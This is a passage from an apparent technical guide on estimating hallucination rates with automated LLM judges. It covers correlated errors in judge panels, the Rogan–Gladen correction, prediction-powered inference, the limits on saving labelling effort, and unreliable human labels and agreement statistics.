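More evidence can make a judge less accurate. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the supplied passage and answer from its own knowledge. It gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, but only 33.7% of the time when the passage made a plausible case for another one. The questions had more than one acceptable answer, so the model was not necessarily replacing a true answer with a false one. Still, a judge this easily swayed could abandon a correct answer after finding one persuasive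 page.

An agent judge can avoid the limitation if it can observe the fact itself. If an assistant claims that a piece of code sorts a list, the judge can run the code and check the output. If the company has a test version of the system that accepts or refuses warranty claims, the judge can enter a claim for a purchase from 18 months ago and see whether the system accepts it. The judge could then distinguish between two companies with identical pages but different warranties, which a judge limited to the pages could not do. This only works if the test system applies the current rules, and judges can rarely check claims about history or medicine so directly.

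It is not yet clear how much agent judges improve verdicts in practice. A survey by You and colleagues compared five of them on three test sets and found uneven gains. Those sets mostly measure whether a judge prefers the same answers as people, so they reveal little about whether it finds the right evidence. The survey calls for tests designed to measure that.

Search also makes scores harder to reproduce, because the same query can return different pages a month later. Testers should save the pages the judge used for each verdict. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a lower score came from a worse assistant or from different search results.

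### Panels of judges

Another way to deal with unreliable judges is to use several and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of answers and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two judges are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, or 2.8%

This calculation depends on independence. Some answers may mislead all the judges at once, perhaps because the wording is ambiguous or because the models learned the same falsehood. Let *s* be the share of such answers, and let *q* be each judge's error rate on the rest. To keep each judge's total error rate at 10%, *q* must equal (0.1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*). The majority's error rate is then:

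*s* + (1 − *s*) × (3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³)

| Answers that mislead all three judges (*s*) | Correlation between two judges' errors | Majority error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.8% |
| 4% | 0.38 | 5.1% |
| 8% | 0.78 | 8.1% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |

The panel of three judges costs three times as much as one judge. It lowers the error rate by 7.2 percentage points if the judges' errors are independent, but by only 1.9 points if 8% of answers mislead all three.

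Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open, which is essentially a groundedness verdict. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

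A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, it is:

effective number = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The average vote of these nine judges therefore varies about as much as the average vote of two independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective number of independent judges above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

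The panel was right on 72.0% of the items. A simulation with independent votes and items of varying difficulty predicted about 94%. Methods that gave more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct labels.

The panel's accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points above the average judge's but only 0.2 points above that of the best one, Qwen3-32B. On two related sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, the best judge varied, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead on one of the related sets, and a tester needs human labels to know which judge is best. Panels are still useful without those labels because they avoid the risk of relying on the worst judge.

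Kohli's figures may overstate how often judges err in ordinary hallucination tests. The sample was chosen to include many items on which people disagreed, and the judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of them. Some of these "errors" may reflect a reasonable reading that the models shared but most annotators did not.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found correlated errors on a different task, in which ten open-weight judges compared pairs of answers. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.21, so the ten judges together provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. Using different models reduced the correlation but did not remove it. It averaged 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between judges that differed only in the random seed used in training.

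The paper also warns against counting every vote as a separate observation. When ten judges compare 100 pairs, treating their 1,000 votes as independent understates the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85, so a confidence interval calculated this way should be about 1.7 times as wide.

Combining judges works best when they make different errors, and judges with the same overall accuracy can still differ in this way. Liu and colleagues tested gpt-6-sol and a much cheaper model, pplx, on 2,675 answers with their source texts. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%, but gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound answers, while pplx missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. At these rates, gpt-6-sol would report hallucinations in about 52% of the answers and pplx in about 26%, compared with the 35% that humans found.

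Pplx is a *decision model*, which chooses from a fixed list of verdicts and gives each a probability, without writing an explanation. Liu and colleagues combined three such models in a cascade. The most accurate model judged every answer first and passed those it was least confident about to the second, which could pass some to the third. On three of five types of hallucination, the cascade beat the best single decision model by 1.9 to 3.3 points, and it matched or exceeded gpt-6-sol at 1% to 3% of the cost. The researchers caution that the result is optimistic because they chose the cascade's settings on the same answers they used to evaluate it. A cascade also cannot correct the first model's confident errors.

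A panel does not protect against an error in the material that all its members receive. If nine judges read the outdated warranty page correctly, all nine pass the claim about 24 months, and their agreement is no further evidence that the claim is true. One judge that reads the page and another that tests the claims system would be more useful, even if both used the same model.

Testers often use disagreement within a panel of judges to decide which answers people should review. This finds many uncertain cases, but unanimous verdicts need checking too, because all the judges can make the same mistake. Kohli's nine judges agreed on the label for 319 items, and 29 of those labels (about 9%) were wrong.

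## Correcting an automatic score with human labels

Comparing automatic judges' verdicts with human labels can reveal a mistake that all the judges make, whereas adding more judges cannot. Testers call this comparison "calibration", although they use the word for three different tasks.

Testers can use human labels to tune the judge's prompt until its verdicts agree better with people's, which changes the judge itself. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns testers not to measure the tuned judge's errors on the labels they tuned it with, even if they only looked at a few disagreements and adjusted the wording. The new prompt suits those items, so the judge looks more accurate on them than it is elsewhere.

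Calibration can also mean making the judge's stated confidence match its accuracy. A judge is calibrated in this sense if 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. A calibrated judge can still miscount hallucinations. Suppose it gives each of 100 answers a 30% chance of being a hallucination, and 30 of them are. The judge is calibrated on these answers, but if it only flags those with a chance above 50%, it counts no hallucinations.

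Calibration can also mean correcting the overall hallucination rate without changing the judge's individual verdicts. The tester uses human labels to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, then adjusts the rate. The corrected rate still reflects the criterion that people applied, so if they labelled groundedness, it is a rate of ungrounded answers rather than false ones.

### From the flagged rate to the hallucination rate

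Suppose the company's assistant gives 10,000 answers and 2% of them are hallucinations. The judge flags 80% of the hallucinated answers (a sensitivity of 0.80) and passes 95% of the sound ones (a specificity of 0.95).

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 6.5% of answers as hallucinated, more than three times the true rate, and 490 of its 650 flags are false alarms. Sound answers outnumber hallucinated ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces three times as many flags as the real hallucinations do.

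The judge's verdicts are right for 94.7% of the answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people on a share *a* of the answers can still misstate a rate by as much as 1 − *a*. Here the limit is 5.3 percentage points, and the actual error is 4.5. A judge can err in opposite directions for two systems, so agreement alone guarantees the right ranking only if their true rates differ by more than 2(1 − *a*), which is 10 percentage points at 95% agreement.

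The true rate can be recovered from the flagged rate if the judge's error rates are known. Let *h* be the share of answers that are hallucinated, *r* the share that the judge flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. Hallucinated answers contribute *h·Se* to the flagged share, and false alarms contribute (1 − *h*)(1 − *Sp*):

*r* = *h·Se* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *Sp*)

Collecting the terms that contain *h* gives *r* = (1 − *Sp*) + *h*(*Se* + *Sp* − 1), and solving for *h* gives:

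*h* = (*r* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

In the example, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 ÷ 0.75 = 0.02, the true rate. This formula is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is the difference between how often the judge flags hallucinated answers and how often it flags sound ones, here 80% minus 5%. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1. A judge with a *J* of 0 flags both kinds equally often, so its flagged rate does not depend on the true rate and cannot be used to estimate it.

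The raw score can also be too low. This judge's false alarms and misses cancel out when the true hallucination rate is 20%, so the score is too high below that rate and too low above it. If half the answers were hallucinated, the judge would flag only 42.5% of all answers.

Other sources may reverse the symbols in the formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of *correct* answers, so its "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, which is called specificity here. (This paper is separate from the experiment with false answer keys, whose first author is also named Lee.) With the paper's definitions, the example has a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.80 and an accepted share of 0.935, and the formula correctly gives 98% correct answers. Someone who used the accepted share without swapping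 the other two figures would get 118%.

The correction also works for tests with more than two verdicts, such as support, contradiction and absence. The tester then needs a table showing how often the judge gives each verdict for each true label, and enough human labels to fill in every cell. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 items with six possible ratings and used 200 labelled items for the correction. One rating truly applied to 250 items, but the judge assigned it to 312 on average. The corrected estimate was 265. The correction removed most of the bias but raised the standard error of the estimate from 2.4 to 11.8.

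### How precise the corrected rate is

In practice, the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected rate. Let *n* be the number of answers that the judge scores, *m*ₕ the number of hallucinated answers in the calibration set and *m*ₛ the number of sound ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

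variance = [ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *h*²·*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*ₕ + (1 − *h*)²·*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*ₛ ] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

The three terms in the square brackets come from the limited number of judged answers, the uncertainty about sensitivity and the uncertainty about specificity. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate.

With 100 human labels of each kind, the terms are 0.0000061, 0.0000006 and 0.0004562. Dividing their sum by 0.75² gives a variance of 0.000823, and the interval is 2% ± 5.6 percentage points. Since a rate cannot be negative, the tester can only place it between 0% and 7.6%.

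Almost all of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity. Among 100 sound answers, a judge with a specificity of 0.95 raises five false alarms on average, but by chance it could easily raise three or seven. Three would give an estimated specificity of 0.97 and a corrected rate of 4.5%, while seven would give 0.93 and an impossible corrected rate of −0.7%. Lee and colleagues make their intervals more reliable in small samples by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each estimate, and they cut off any part of the interval outside 0% to 100%.

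When hallucinations are rare, it therefore makes sense to label more sound answers than hallucinated ones. Labelling 1,000 sound and 100 hallucinated answers shrinks the interval to ±1.9 points, while splitting the same 1,100 labels equally would give ±2.5. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of answers, the interval would only shrink from ±1.9 to ±1.8.

Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few answers of each kind first, perhaps ten, and then splitting the remaining budget according to a rule:

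*m*ₕ ÷ *m*ₛ ≈ *r*/(1 − *r*) × √[(1 − *Se*)/(1 − *Sp*)]

In the example, the rule gives about 134 hallucinated and 966 sound answers. It is an approximation for accurate judges, and it uses the flagged rate because the true rate is unknown. Minimising the variance formula directly gives about 40 and 1,060. Both splits give ±1.9, so the tester does not need to find the exact best split.

Finding the hallucinated answers is a bigger problem. At a rate of 2%, people would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen answers to find 100 hallucinations, which would already give them the rate to within 0.4 percentage points without any judge. Checking only the answers the judge flagged would be quicker, but it would leave out every hallucination the judge missed, so the judge's sensitivity would come out as 100%. Planted errors would be quick to produce, but the judge's sensitivity to them may differ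 from its sensitivity to natural ones.

### When the judge adds nothing

The company could instead use its calibration labels to estimate the rate directly. If people label a simple random sample of 1,100 answers, the variance is *h*(1 − *h*)/1,100 and the interval is ±0.8 points. Using the same number of labels for the Rogan–Gladen correction, along with 10,000 automatic verdicts, gives a wider interval of ±1.9 points. About 210 human labels on randomly sampled answers would also give ±1.9 points.

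Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats people working alone. If the calibration set is a large random sample and the judge scores an unlimited number of answers, the correction has the lower variance when:

*h*(1 − *h*) > [ *h·Se*(1 − *Se*) + (1 − *h*)·*Sp*(1 − *Sp*) ] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

In the example, the left side is 0.0196 and the right side is 0.0884, so the correction has about four and a half times the variance. If a judge is equally accurate on both kinds of answer and is right 85% of the time or less, the correction doesn't help at any hallucination rate. If such a judge is right 95% of the time, the correction helps only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. At a true rate of 2%, the judge would have to be right more than 98% of the time for the correction to help.

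Existing judges do not always meet this condition. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. In every case, an estimate from human labels alone would have been more precise. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest to meeting the condition. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. Whether a judge is good enough therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

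### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* is a newer method that uses the same human labels differently. Instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity, the tester measures the judge's average error on a random sample of labelled answers and subtracts it from the flagged rate on the rest:

estimate = *r* on the unlabelled answers − (*r* − *h* on the labelled answers)

Suppose an automatic judge has scored 10,000 answers, and people label another 1,100 chosen at random. They find hallucinations in about 2% of the 1,100, while the judge flags about 6.5% of them, so the judge overestimates the rate by about 4.5 percentage points. The judge also flags 6.5% of the other 10,000, and subtracting the 4.5 points gives a corrected estimate of about 2%.

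With *m* labelled and *n* unlabelled answers, the variance is:

variance = *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + [ *d* − (*r* − *h*)² ]/*m*

Here *d* is the share of answers on which the judge and people disagree, 5.3% in the example. The interval is ±1.4 points, narrower than with the Rogan–Gladen correction but wider than the ±0.8 from the 1,100 human labels alone, because the method relies too heavily on a judge that is wrong more often than the assistant hallucinates.

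The tuned version of prediction-powered inference, often called PPI++, solves this by choosing how much weight to give the judge. It starts from the hallucination rate that people found and adjusts it:

estimate = *h* on the labelled answers + *λ* × (*r* on the unlabelled answers − *r* on the labelled answers)

If the judge flags 7.5% of the labelled answers but only 6.5% of the others, the labelled sample probably contains more than its share of hallucinations, so the estimate should go down. The weight *λ* determines how far. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the untuned method. The weight with the lowest variance is:

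*λ* = *h*(1 − *h*)(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ [ (1 + *m*/*n*)·*r*(1 − *r*) ]

In the example, the weight is 0.22, so a one-point difference between the flagged rates moves the estimate by 0.22 points. The interval is ±0.76 points, compared with ±0.83 from human labels alone. With large samples, the tuned version never does worse than human labels alone, because tuning can set the weight close to 0.

The gain depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo expresses it as an effective number of labels:

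effective labels = *m* ÷ [ 1 − *ρ*² × *n*/(*n* + *m*) ]

In the example, *ρ*² is 0.18, so the 1,100 human labels combined with the judge's 10,000 verdicts give an estimate as precise as 1,315 human labels alone would. This saves people from labelling another 215 answers.

The same judge is much more useful when hallucinations are more common. The table holds the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed, with 1,100 randomly chosen labelled answers and 10,000 unlabelled ones. The middle four columns show the half-width of the 95% interval in percentage points.

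| True rate | Judge flags | People alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned | Effective labels, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1,315 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1,887 |
| 20% | 20.0% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2,230 |
| 50% | 42.5% | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2,284 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order holds generally for large samples with two possible verdicts. The tuned version has the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach, the untuned version comes next, and Rogan–Gladen has the highest of the three unless the judge is perfect. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the hallucination rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make the observed verdicts and labels most probable, is as precise as the tuned version. *Robust LLM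 Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and allows them to differ between groups of answers.

In simulations with 2,000 items and judges that were right only 60% of the time, Chen and colleagues found that Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned prediction-powered inference. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. A random 10% of the votes served as human labels, and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judged the rest. The average 90% interval for Claude's win rate was 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with untuned prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with the tuned version.

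Those results favour the tuned version, but they don't support using the judges. With 41 to 49 human labels alone, the usual formula gives intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the tuned intervals. The judges' *J* was only 0.14 to 0.46, so their scores could add little information, and estimating the weight from so few labels probably reduced precision somewhat.

### What happens when the answers change

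All these intervals assume that the labelled answers represent the ones being scored. That assumption may no longer hold if a company labels a sample once and reuses it for months, and the methods differ in which changes they can handle.

This is because of the weight *λ*. When calculated from a random labelled sample, the Rogan–Gladen correction uses the same formula as the tuned version, but with *λ* set to 1 ÷ *J*, which is 1.33 in the example. If the true rate changes while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the flagged rate changes by *J* times as much, so only a weight of 1 ÷ *J* restores the full change. Any smaller weight leaves the estimate too close to the old rate. However, the larger weight also magnifies any random variation or change in the judge's errors.

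The next table applies the old labels, with a true hallucination rate of 2% and a flagged rate of 6.5%, to two new sets of answers. In the first set, the hallucination rate has doubled to 4% and the judge is as accurate as before, so it flags 8.0% of answers. In the second, the hallucination rate is still 2%, but the assistant writes in a style that causes more false flags. This lowers the judge's specificity to 0.93, so it flags 8.5%.

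| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate when the true rate is now 4% | Estimate when the true rate is still 2% but specificity has fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old human labels alone | *h* | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Tuned prediction-powered | *h* − *λr* | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Untuned prediction-powered | *r* − *h* | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | *Se* and *Sp* | 4.0% | 4.6% |

Rogan–Gladen gives the correct rate after the first change but the least accurate estimate after the second. Untuned prediction-powered inference stays accurate as long as the judge's average error remains 4.5 points, but a change in the hallucination rate alone normally alters that error. The tuned version's estimate barely moves after either change, which helps only if the true rate has stayed the same. The judge flags almost the same share of answers in both cases, so its verdicts alone cannot show which change has occurred.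 New human labels can, and if people label a random sample of the answers now being scored, all the methods are valid again.

Lee and colleagues confirmed the advantage of Rogan–Gladen in a simulation that kept the share of correct answers at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. However, they gave the judge the same error rates in both sets, so the simulation does not test whether real judges meet this assumption. They acknowledge that the length or style of answers could break it. Chen and colleagues assume that people label a random sample, and they leave changes in the data to later work.

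In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption on real answers and found that it can fail badly. The assumption matters most when a tester tries to save work by labelling one system's answers and reusing the judge's estimated error rates for another. Fiedler compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. When Mistral Large judged the biology answers, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

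| Method, biology questions | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate sets | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was the better model, but the raw judge ranked Qwen higher, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections were too imprecise to be useful. The tuned version ranked the models correctly but overstated the difference so much that its interval did not contain the true value.

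Checking whether *J* differs between the models would have revealed the problem in biology, but not in mathematics, where the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. With the same judge, the confidence interval for the difference in *J* included zero, so sharing a calibration set seemed justified. Yet the shared Rogan–Gladen estimate put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The tuned version with separate sets put Qwen ahead by 0.9 points, and its interval included the true difference.

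Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each system, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when *J* is low or differs between systems. This requires labels for each system, so it saves less labeling than a shared calibration set would. The case study covers only two subjects in depth, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

For a company with one assistant, the tuned version with a fresh random sample is usually the best choice. Rogan–Gladen is a reasonable fallback if the company can't label new answers but has enough old labels of both kinds and evidence that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

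### Very small samples

Many testers have only a few dozen human labels. Arawjo examined this situation while developing evalstats, a software package that applies the tuned correction to common statistical tests. The package requires at least 15 human labels for each system or condition being compared, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. These figures are based partly on simulations and partly on earlier evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than using human labels alone when labels are very scarce. With so few labels, the estimated weight *λ* is unreliable, so evalstats pulls it towards a more stable value.

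Arawjo also gives rules for when a judge is worth using. With a *ρ*² of at least 0.4, each human label is worth about one and a half labels, and below 0.2 the gain is too small to rely on. For two-option verdicts, those thresholds correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. The judge in the 10,000-answer example falls below both lower thresholds, with a *ρ*² of 0.18 and a kappa of 0.36, although its verdicts are right 94.7% of the time.

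The correction is still needed when a judge agrees well with people. Arawjo's simulations compared two equally good systems using the raw scores of a biased judge. A sound test should wrongly report a difference (a false positive) 5% of the time. For ratings on a five-point scale, the false positive rate was highest when a common measure of agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call almost perfect. For two-option verdicts, more agreement did reduce the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false positives about 37% of the time. A likely reason is that a judge with little random noise applies its bias consistently, which makes a small bias look like a real difference between the systems. With the tuned correction, the false positive rate stayed near 5%, provided that people labelled a random sample.

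Comparing uncorrected automatic scores can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo constructed an example in which an assistant gave feedback on 60 practice interviews, once in its normal style and once in a plainer, shorter one. The plain version was better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the automatic judge tended to give longer texts higher scores and rated it 0.08 points lower. After correction with 15 human labels per version, the plain version was ahead by 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The data were synthetic, so the example shows how the correction works but doesn't establish how often it would succeed.

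The recommended 30 labels are far too few for rare hallucinations. At a true rate of 2%, a random sample of 30 answers contains no hallucinations 55% of the time. The judge in the example also has a 20% chance of agreeing with people on all 30. The correction would then subtract nothing, and the company would report 6.5% with unjustified confidence. When agreement is perfect, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to the sample, one false alarm and one miss. This leaves the estimated average error at zero but widens the interval, which better reflects the uncertainty but does not reveal the true rate.

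### How much human labelling a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference could save a great deal of labelling if judges were good enough. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on the saving for judges that are no better than the systems they evaluate. It applies under four conditions:

- Both the true score and the judge's score of each answer have only two values, such as right and wrong.
- People label an independent random sample of the answers.
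- The method of correction is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average.
- The judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation.

Under these conditions, no method can reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by more than half, however many answers the judge scores. Dorner and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker version of this result for judges that score on a continuous scale.

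The limit follows from the correlation *ρ* between the judge's scores and the true ones. With unlimited automatic scores, the best possible method makes each human label worth 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²) human labels used alone. That factor exceeds 2 only if *ρ*² is above one half, which the theorem shows is impossible for a judge no better than the model.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. The judge answers the same questions, also gets 90 right, and marks the model correct whenever their answers match. In the best case for the judge, they never make the same mistake, so their answers match on 80 questions and the judge marks the other 20 wrong. Ten of those are the model's mistakes and ten are the judge's own, so half of the answers marked wrong are right. *ρ*² is then 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If the model and the judge share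 five mistakes, *ρ*² falls to 0.20 and each label is worth only 1.25. Language models often share mistakes, so the real saving is likely to be well below the limit.

Without any correction, such a judge can even rank models in reverse. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 two-option questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets those 80 plus 10 more. Where the judge is wrong, a model earns a point for sharing its mistake and none for answering correctly, so model A scores 95 and model B scores 90, although B is better. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on questions with two options if every model gets right whatever the judge gets right. With real models, the ranking changed considerably but did not fully reverse when Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, provided the answer key for the ten best models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

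In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using an automatic judge rarely reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half, and did so only when the best models of 2024 judged much weaker ones. Judges have since improved a great deal, but so have the models they evaluate, and the theorem depends only on which of the two is more accurate.

A judge in a groundedness test has an easier task than the one in the yes-or-no example, because it can compare the answer with a page instead of having to know the answer itself. It may therefore be more accurate than the assistant it checks. By the same algebra, however, a judge that does better than chance still can't halve the labelling if it is wrong about more answers than the assistant hallucinates, because each human label is then worth less than two labels used without the judge. In the 10,000-answer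 example, the judge is wrong on 5.3% of the answers and the assistant hallucinates in 2%, so even with unlimited verdicts each label would be worth only 1.22. If the assistant hallucinated in 20% of its answers, the same judge would be wrong on 8% and each label could be worth almost 2.3. The same judge therefore saves less labelling as the assistant improves.

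## How far human labels can be trusted

Every method of correcting an automatic score treats the human label as correct. When hallucinations are rare, even a few wrong labels can distort the corrected score. Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 of the support assistant's answers, 20 of which are hallucinated, and gets 95% of each kind right. The reviewer flags 19 of the 20 hallucinated answers and 49 of the 980 sound ones, so the measured hallucination rate is 6.8% instead of 2%. A reviewer who is right 99% of the time would still report about 3%. Labelling more answers with the same accuracy would narrow the confidence interval without bringing the estimate closer to 2%.

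Wrong labels also make the judge look worse. A perfect judge would flag only the 20 real hallucinations, so it would match just 19 of the reviewer's 68 flags. Its sensitivity would appear to be 28%, and the company might discard the judge even though it had made no mistakes.

A human label can mislead because the reviewer made a mistake, because the answer has no single right label, or because the reviewer checked the answer against a reference page that is wrong. Careful reading prevents many reviewer mistakes, but it can't settle an ambiguous answer or correct the page.

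### Mistakes by trained annotators

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured how often trained people get such labels wrong. They built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from reference texts. The texts average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Eighteen annotators marked each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. After two rounds of training, an individual annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. These percentages presumably measure agreement with the researchers, who audited the work, so they depend on the researchers being right.

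A second annotator's opinion helped less than it would have if the annotators' mistakes were independent. If two people are each right on 77% of yes-or-no items and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right on 59% of items and both wrong on 5%, so the labels they agree on will be right 92% of the time. With four labels to choose from, independent mistakes would match even less often. The annotators therefore probably tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

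Two careful people can easily make the same mistake. Both may overlook the one line in a long document that supports a claim, or follow the same badly worded instruction. Because almost every answer is sound, two hurried reviewers may also pass almost everything, and they will then agree nearly all the time.

Such mistakes remain in published test sets. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 items from 14 sets. Each item has a document, a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. Four language models judged every item. The researchers selected the items where at least one model contradicted the human label and three automatic judges approved of its reasoning. People then inspected these 344 items and found that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous and 68 were mistakes by the model.

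In one set of news summaries, the corrections raised the number of statements labeled supported from 47 to 62 and cut the number labeled unsupported from 47 to 21, partly by removing ambiguous items. The original annotators had apparently rejected many statements that the documents supported. A judge that correctly passed those statements would have seemed to miss hallucinations.

Cleaning up the labels also changed the ranking of models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth of nine. Seo and colleagues found wrong or ambiguous labels on 16% of the items, but they warn against applying this figure to the original test sets, because they had already filtered out about 45% of the examples and balanced the rest. They also did not inspect 1,405 of the items, where people and models could have made the same mistake.

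### What agreement statistics measure

Testers usually don't know the true labels, so they report how often annotators agree. Suppose two reviewers independently label the same 1,000 answers. Each flags 20, but only 5 of those answers are the same.

| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A flags | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Reviewer A passes | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

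The reviewers agree on 970 answers, or 97%. However, two people who each flagged 2% of the answers at random would agree on 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.08%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore low:

κ = (0.970 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) = 0.23

If each reviewer had flagged half the answers, the same 97% agreement would have given a κ of 0.94.

Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of answers that the reviewers flag. It gives 0.97 for this table, so a tester could describe the same labels as poor or excellent depending on which statistic they chose. AC1 is high because the reviewers agree on nearly all the sound answers, while kappa is low because they rarely flag the same answers. For a hallucination test, it matters more that both reviewers flagged only 5 of the 35 answers that either of them flagged.

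Publishing all four counts avoids the problem. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), which compares automatic graders with one another, reports agreement within each class alongside both statistics, because about 70% of its verdicts fall into one class. It also reports the direction of the disagreements. GPT-5 changed 129 of the original grader's verdicts from "violated" to "applied" and only 20 the other way, so it was more lenient than the original grader, which an agreement score alone would not show.

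Agreement statistics cannot establish which reviewer is right. Suppose every flag in the table is correct and the reviewers miss hallucinations independently. Reviewer A flagged 5 of the 20 hallucinations that B found, which suggests that A finds about a quarter of them. A's 20 flags then imply about 80 hallucinated answers, a true rate of 8%, and both reviewers missed 45 of them. Suppose instead that both reviewers catch every hallucination but sometimes flag a sound answer by mistake. Then only the 5 shared flags are correct, and the true rate is 0.5%.

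### Answers with no single right label

Annotators can also disagree because some summaries are borderline cases. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) added two labels for summaries that fall between sound and hallucinated. A "benign" hallucination adds something that the source does not support but that common knowledge or logic does, so a reader would accept it. "Questionable" means that people could differ over whether the text is a hallucination. Anything clearly unsupported and not benign is "unwanted".

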